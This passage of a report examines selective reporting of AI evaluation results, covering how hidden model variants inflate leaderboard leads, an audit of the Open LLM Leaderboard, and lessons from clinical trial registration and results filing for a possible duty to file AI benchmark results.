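| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

The first few variants make the most difference, and going from 27 to 100 adds only about a point. A longer test would help more than a limit on variants. With 5,000 items, the gain from 27 correlated variants would be less than one point.

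A gain of 2.7 points can easily make a model look better than an equally good competitor. Suppose that Arbor's competitor tested only one version of Birch, that Birch is also a 70% model, and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Alder would count as significantly better under a standard one-sided test at the 5% level if it led by at least 3.4 points. If Alder's score is the best of 27 and the others are not disclosed, with a correlation of 0.56 among the variants, it will have a lead that large about 35% of the time.

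### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Readers could correct for hidden variants if they knew how many there were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, start from the published lead instead and ask how many hidden variants it could survive. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the item-level records of the two public models to calculate the lead, its standard error, and the correlation between the two scores.
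2. Assume a minimum correlation between the developer's hidden variants.
3. Assume that every variant is exactly as good as the rival, which is the case where luck is most likely to produce a false lead. Calculate the chance that the best of k variants would lead by at least the observed margin.
4. Find the largest k for which this chance is 5% or less.

Repeating the last three steps for other correlations gives a curve. For example, it might show that a lead survives up to 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the developer tested.

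The formula for the third step is:

chance = average over G of [1 − Φ((lead − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k]

The lead is measured in units of one score's standard error. G is the luck that affects every variant's lead equally, such as a low score for the rival by chance. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value, so Φ(…) is the chance that one variant's lead is too small. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k leads are too small, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one is big enough.

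Yang and Chen calculated the lead that a developer would need with 27 variants, if the correlation with the rival is 0.5. The last column converts their figures to points for Alder on the 500-item test:

| Assumption | Standard errors needed | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden variants | 1.65 | 3.4 |
| 27 variants, correlation at least 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.7 |
| 27 variants, correlation at least 0.71 | 2.54 | 5.2 |
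| 27 variants, correlation at least 0.56 | 2.68 | 5.5 |
| 27 variants, correlation at least 0.42 | 2.77 | 5.7 |
| 27 variants, any correlation | 2.90 | 5.9 |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of variants. It works for any correlation but requires a bigger lead than necessary if the variants are similar. At a correlation of 0.56, for instance, 27 variants give only as many chances of a lucky score as 14 independent ones.

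### The right correlation

The correlation is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody outside the company can measure it. Yang and Chen took their value, 0.56, from the least similar pair in 12 families of public models. In a broader collection of 45 families, 17 had a pair with a correlation below 0.56. A company's private variants could be more or less alike than these public models.

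Even for public models, the answer depends on what one measures. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the variants' answers had a typical correlation of about 0.9. But the typical correlation was only 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores, which is how the Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models.

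The difference arises because GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, has a noisier score than MMLU, with 14,042. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the variance in the average. The variants' results were also much less correlated with each other on GSM8K. In the Alder example, the expected gain from 27 variants would be 1.3 points at a correlation of 0.9 and 3.0 points at 0.46.

Treating MMLU's 57 subjects as the random sample, instead of its individual questions, raises the correlation for the average score to 0.92. Neither approach is wrong. Sampling by subject accounts for chance in which subjects the designers picked, rather than in which questions they picked within each subject.

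### The audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied their method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had item-level results for 395 models. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than another developer's neighboring model in the ranking. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested nothing in private. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what the test requires.

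The number 391 is less alarming than it sounds, because neighbors in a list of hundreds of models will usually be close together. The audit also doesn't cast doubt on the gap between the top of the ranking and the middle. But the order of neighboring models carried almost no information, and hidden variants were a minor reason for that.

The three remaining claims show how the curve works:

- The top-ranked model led by 2.61 standard errors. At a correlation of 0.56, this survives 17 hidden variants but not 27. To survive 27, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the method's other inputs.
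- The second-ranked model led by 3.26 standard errors, but was so similar to its rival that the main method didn't apply at 0.56. The lead was big enough to pass the Bonferroni correction.
- The third-ranked model led by 1.81 standard errors, and its claim fails with only three hidden variants.

On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model's lead of 3.01 standard errors held under every adjustment for 27 privately tested variants at a correlation of 0.56. So some published leads are robust even against a lot of private testing. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena and is only a reference point, since nobody has documented private testing on that scale for these leaderboards.

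The method also assumes that scores are normally distributed and, in the main audit, that questions are independent draws from a larger pool. The assumed correlation must hold for every pair of hidden variants, because one unusual variant can provide an extra chance of a lucky score. A successful result shows only that at least one of the developer's variants beats the rival, and that variant may not be the one the developer released.

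The assumption most likely to fail is that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. Developers often test a model, change it in response to the results, and test it again. This can produce a model that is good at one benchmark's questions without being better in general, and the calculation doesn't cover it. Yang and Chen found no public evidence that the assumption held for any model in their audit.

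They suggest that leaderboard operators ask each developer to report how many candidates it tested and to provide a record showing that it chose them before testing began. A result record could include a field for the number, but a developer that wanted to hide its failed variants could enter 1. Operators that run every test themselves could check the number against their own logs.

Their other suggestion is that the operator retest the chosen model on new questions, where the luck from the first test won't carry over. This doesn't require the developer to be honest about how many variants it tested. Arbor's best variant, which scored 74% on the original 500 questions, would be expected to score about 70% on 500 new ones, whether Arbor had tested 27 variants or 270. The operator would have to keep the new questions secret until Arbor had chosen a variant, and publish the second score even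 if it was disappointing.

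## Would a duty to file results reduce selective reporting?

Databases of AI results can't be checked against an outside list of the tests that were run, because no such list exists. Medicine has one for many clinical trials, because US law requires researchers to register them publicly and later file the results in the same registry. Researchers have studied the effects of this requirement for more than a decade, so clinical trials are the best available guide to what a similar duty might do for AI evaluations.

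### How ClinicalTrials.gov works

The US National Library of Medicine runs the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. A trial's sponsor first files a plan that describes the treatment, the participants and the outcomes it will measure, and names at least one primary outcome, which is the main thing the trial is meant to test. If the primary outcome shows no benefit, the sponsor can't easily present another outcome as primary, because anyone can look up the original plan.

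The results come later, in standard tables that show how many people were in each treatment group, their results on each outcome, and their adverse events (medical problems during the trial). The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made filing a legal duty for many trials. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and file results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when they collect the last data on the primary outcome.

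The duty has wide gaps. It excludes phase 1 trials (small early tests, mostly of safety), behavioral treatments and observational studies. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, estimate that the duty applies to fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023. Several of them worked at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law. Sponsors seeking approval for a product can also delay filing their results, and any sponsor can ask for an extension.

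### What a fixed form adds

Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, compared the registry with medical journals. They found 202 drug trials with results in both places and checked whether each version contained the numbers that other researchers would need to combine it with similar trials:

| Information | Complete in the registry | Complete in the article |
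|---|---|---|
| Participant flow (how many people joined, dropped out and were analyzed) | 64% | 48% |
| Efficacy | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

Riveros and colleagues suggest two reasons why trial results were reported more completely in the registry than in journal articles. The form reminds researchers what to report, and registry staff check each submission and can ask for corrections before posting it.

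The form doesn't improve the reporting of items it leaves out. Only 1% of the registry entries gave the number of people assessed for the trial, compared with 65% of the articles. In trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient had a stroke, articles were also more likely to give the number of patients affected (66% versus 55%), because many registry entries gave a percentage instead.

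The reporting of deaths is another example. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues, 2026) compared the registry entries and journal articles for 45 trials. More registry entries than articles included serious adverse events (69% vs. 58%), but fewer included deaths (44% vs. 60%). The registry had no separate field for deaths until a 2017 rule added one, so sponsors of older trials had to mention them elsewhere in the entry.

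Sponsors can also be selective about which fields they fill in. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only half of the completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value for the first primary outcome. Of the trials that did, 60% had a significant result, and the share seemed much lower among those that gave neither. Readers can often work out the comparison from the raw numbers if they know to do it.

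These findings suggest that AI evaluators would report more settings if the form required them. Evaluation Cards found none of the basic settings in developers' own records, but those records follow a schema that lets contributors leave the settings out.

Riveros and colleagues sampled only trials that had filed results, so their comparison doesn't cover trials that filed none. The four percentages in the registry column could have been the same even if half of all sponsors had ignored the law. The study does show that filing makes public some results that would otherwise be hidden. Of the 594 trials for which the researchers looked for an article, 297 had none, so the registry was the main place to find their results, at least until an article came out.

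### When the registry and the article disagree

Readers can check a published result against a second public version of it. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared ClinicalTrials.gov entries with journal articles for 94 phase III trials (large trials, usually the last before approval) from high-impact journals. They found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials.

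This number includes cases where the two versions used different formats and could not be compared, so it is not a rate of misconduct. For example, 26% of the trials had conflicting information on serious adverse events, and another 30% could not be compared, often because one source gave a total and the other a breakdown. The number also leaves out race and ethnicity, and including them raises it to 87%.

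The most worrying disagreements concern the primary outcome, on which the registry and the article conflicted in 20 of the 94 trials (21%). In 19 of those trials they had different results for the same outcome, and in the other they had different outcomes. Many of the discrepancies in the study were small. Some may have innocent causes, such as a sponsor analyzing later data for the article without updating the registry, but a reader still can't tell which number is right.

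An AI developer that filed a record and also published a system card would create the same problem, unless it generated the card's numbers from the record. Talebi and colleagues want researchers to explain in the article any differences from the filed results, and journal editors to check for them.

### Naming the outcome in advance

The most striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). A significant benefit on the primary outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%).

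Researchers had registered all 25 of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the later trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose an outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in nearly half of the later trials, not far from the success rate of the earlier ones.

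This is suggestive, but registration and publication date coincide perfectly in the sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to improve on it. The NHLBI was also more involved in designing and running the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish a cause.

The paper's tables show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist, and two of those came out in 2000. Their researchers may well have fixed the primary outcome in a private protocol years before registering, but the registry entry can't prove it. All 18 were published by 2007, and only one found a benefit. Most of the drop in trials finding a benefit therefore came before the duty to file results, so the duty can't have caused it.

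Two newer papers don't resolve this question because neither compares trials from before and after registration became normal. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favored the treatment on the primary outcome. In *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, the share of fertility trials without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, but the first period contains only five trials.

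Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2018) covered 37 studies that made this comparison. The share of reports whose outcomes departed from the plan ranged from 14% to 100% across those studies. Peer reviewers could catch such changes, but Riveros and colleagues cite a survey in which only 34% of reviewers had looked at the registry.

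### What the legal duty changed

The best test of the 2007 law starts from a list of trials that doesn't depend on what sponsors chose to publish. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* uses the trials behind newly approved neuropsychiatric drugs, and compares those that the law covered with earlier ones:

| | Before the law | Under the law |
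|---|---|---|
| All trials | 101 | 41 |
| Results in the registry | 10 | 41 |
| Positive trials | 72 | 35 |
| Trials that were not positive | 29 | 6 |
| – of these, unpublished | 10 | 0 |
| – of these, published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |

The share of positive trials rose from 71% to 85%. The sample includes unpublished trials, and a duty to report results doesn't change them, so the rise isn't a failure of the law.

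The better measure is how far the published record differs from the full one. Before the law, journals had published 91 of the 101 trials. Taking the seven misleading articles at face value, 79 of the 91 (87%) looked positive, but only 71% of all the trials were. Under the law, 36 of 41 published trials (88%) looked positive, and the true figure for all the trials was 85%. The published success rate was almost the same in both periods, but the exaggeration fell from about 16 percentage points to two.

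However, only six trials in the later group were not positive. The drop in hidden or misreported trials, from 17 out of 29 to one out of six, could be chance (p is about 0.09). The law's effect on filing, which rose from 10% to 100%, is much clearer.

These sponsors also had an unusually strong reason to comply, since they were asking the FDA to approve a drug. Compliance is much worse elsewhere. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely subject to the law and past their deadline. The law firm King & Spalding's note *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the agency didn't disclose which years it examined.

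Without a duty, far fewer sponsors fill in the form. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at trials in the same registry that were due to report by October 2020. It counted only four of the trials without results as subject to the US law, and 89.6% of the due trials had no results there. (The count of four is probably too low, because the tracking software missed older trials that a court had just brought under the law.)

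About 70% of sponsors filed results when they had to, compared with about 10% when almost none had to. British universities differ from the mostly commercial sponsors of drug trials in many other ways, and some may have published their results in journals instead. But both groups had access to the form, so the form alone can't explain a gap this large.

### Enforcement

The penalties the law allows look severe. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), a note by another law firm, lists fines of up to $10,000 for the violations in one proceeding, and up to $10,000 more for each day a sponsor remains in breach after a 30-day grace period. The government can also withhold research grants.

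In practice, the FDA mostly sends letters. It first warns the sponsor with a preliminary notice, and may send a formal notice if the sponsor does nothing. McDermott counts 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones since 2013, and no fines.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The number of trials was over ten times the number of preliminary notices it had sent in 13 years. The FDA has also continued to send letters to individual companies. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) names Duchesnay and Addex as the most recent recipients, in October.

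Califf and colleagues say the notices work very well on the sponsors who get them. This may be true, but they give no figures, and notices that reach so few sponsors can't do much to make the rest file. Confusion also hinders filing. In interviews they cite, trial staff named uncertainty about the requirements and how to submit results as a main obstacle.

Registration makes some enforcement possible without the government. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials and ranks their sponsors because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. Outsiders can do this only because each registered trial has a completion date, which sets the deadline for reporting results. They couldn't do the same for AI evaluations that nobody had announced.

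### Where AI evaluations differ

A clinical trial is hard to run in secret because doctors, patients and ethics committees all know about it. The transfusion trials also typically took just over three years, so a sponsor who registered three weeks late would still know almost nothing about the outcome. An AI developer can run a benchmark thousands of times in three weeks, register the test once it gets a score it likes, and then claim that the test is only starting.

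A duty to register every run wouldn't solve selective reporting. Developers test their models throughout training, mostly to find bugs or decide what to do next, and publishing all of those results would make the important ones hard to find. The duty would also need a rule about what counts as a run, and the confusion over which clinical trials the law covers suggests that such a rule would be hard to write.

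A more workable duty would be triggered by an event outsiders can see, such as the release of a model. The developer would have to file results on a fixed list of benchmarks for the version that customers get. It could still choose that version from dozens of private variants, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena, but it couldn't leave out benchmarks on which that version did badly.

The deadline would have to be much shorter than medicine's 12 months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and had released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 by the end of May 2026. With 12 months to file, it could have submitted its Opus 4.5 results after all three newer models were out, too late to help anyone choose a model.

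In one respect, AI is the easier case. Repeating a clinical trial costs a great deal and exposes more patients to risk, so a hidden result may stay hidden. If Arbor hides Alder's score on a public medical benchmark, anyone with access to Alder can run the test again, for about a dollar per 1,000 short questions by Batzner and colleagues' estimate. The case for a legal duty is therefore strongest for tests that outsiders can't repeat:

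| Test | Can outsiders repeat it? | Value of a duty to file |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark on a released model | Yes, usually cheaply | Low |
| Long agent tasks on a released model | Yes, sometimes for hundreds of dollars a run | Moderate |
| Benchmark with secret questions | Only if its owner agrees | High |
| Dangerous abilities, with safeguards off | Only if the developer gives them access | High |
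| Any test of a model that was never released | No | High, but hard to enforce |

Even after a model is released, outsiders can test it only while the developer still offers it. After that, a result nobody filed may be lost for good.

Some AI evaluations are so similar to clinical trials that the same rules could apply almost unchanged. These slow, expensive studies randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure how well people do a task with and without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for them, drawn partly from medicine, and warns about the freedom researchers have when they don't fix their analysis in advance. It also stresses that the developer may update the model during the study, a problem drug trials rarely have. Researchers therefore need to use the same version throughout.

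### Preregistering a test of the next model

Preregistration means little if the researcher can get the answer first, and anyone can query a released model as often as they like. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose to commit to a model that isn't out yet:

1. The researchers settle their prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
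2. They register all of this, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for the first eligible release.
4. They run the registered analysis on it and report the result.

When researchers use language models to label data, they can keep changing the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. This is a form of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result), though it involves data labels rather than benchmark scores.

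The test used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to identify which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, though presumably none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. A setup counted as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

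The researchers tried 11 setups on 20 models from four companies. When a setup produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). They also registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, as they advise others to do. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and only one of the seven setups that had produced a false finding on the previous model did so again.

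The diary result needs careful interpretation because 53% is a low threshold. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Across all the models, about a quarter of the valid diary results crossed the threshold, so a setup chosen at random would have failed on the next model about three-quarters of the time. The hacks carried over no more often than chance would predict. This supports the proposal, since a researcher gained nothing by searching for a good setup beforehand. But preregistration still left a false-positive rate of about one in four, which only a stricter threshold or more data could reduce.

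Only about one in eight results for the reviews crossed the threshold, and roughly a quarter of the hacks carried over. Some setups seem to have had a bias that persisted from one model to the next.

The same method would suit an independent evaluator. Fenwick Lab could settle its harness, prompts and scoring for SafeReply today and promise to publish the score of the next model from each major developer, whatever the score. Thomas and colleagues estimate a median wait of about ten days for the next eligible model from any of the four companies, so this wouldn't take much time.

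Registering a plan wouldn't bind the developers, because they can test the next model long before anyone else. If the plan were public, they could also prepare for the benchmark it names. Fenwick Lab could prevent that by registering the plan under an embargo, which some registries allow, and publishing it with the results.

An evaluator could also file many plans in private and mention only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that the registry AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and that another registry, the Open Science Framework, eventually makes every plan public. Neither safeguard would catch everything, but a long list of plans without results would at least look suspicious.

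### Official rules for AI

Official documents on AI evaluation are much less demanding than the clinical trial law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, but it is voluntary.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, although developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send a regulator, the EU's AI Office, reports on their most advanced models, including evaluation results. The public may never see this information.

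Neither document requires developers to announce tests in advance in a public registry, publish every run, or file results in a machine-readable format. A developer can follow both and still choose which benchmark scores to put in its launch post.

### Why a developer would file

Filing costs a large AI company little compared with building a model. In clinical trials, reliable filing seems to depend on having someone whose job it is. Califf and colleagues report that companies comply better than universities, and Talebi and colleagues blame poor compliance at universities and smaller companies on staff turnover and a lack of dedicated staff. A duty to file AI evaluation results might likewise be easy for Google to meet and hard for a graduate student, so it would make sense to exempt small groups or help them.

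A duty to file would also be less burdensome if one filing could supply both the database and the tables in a system card, avoiding the duplicate work that Reuel and colleagues warn about.

Confidentiality is a better objection, because a record can reveal private data, dangerous answers, or a model that the developer hasn't announced. For unannounced models, an AI rule could keep results private until release, much as the clinical trial law lets sponsors delay reporting results while they seek approval for a product.

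The biggest obstacle is probably the bad publicity that comes from disclosing bad results. FDA commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of keeping unfavorable results secret "far too often" and says they must publish them regardless of the effect on their share price. McDermott warns that companies could face securities fraud claims if they praised a drug in public while withholding poor results, and that fuller reporting could lead to lower bids for small biotech companies. If an AI developer files a poor score, its rivals can quote it.

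If one developer files all its results while its rivals file only their best scores, its model will look worse than theirs even if it is just as good. This is the strongest argument for applying the duty to every developer. Developers might accept having to disclose their weak results if their competitors had to do the same.

A duty to file results could exist without a law. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. Researchers need to publish, so this gave them a reason to register that didn't depend on the FDA. Leaderboards and large customers could make a similar demand of AI developers by refusing to list or buy a model without a complete set of results. But a leaderboard needs popular models to attract visitors, and if only one requires complete results, developers can take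 their models to another.
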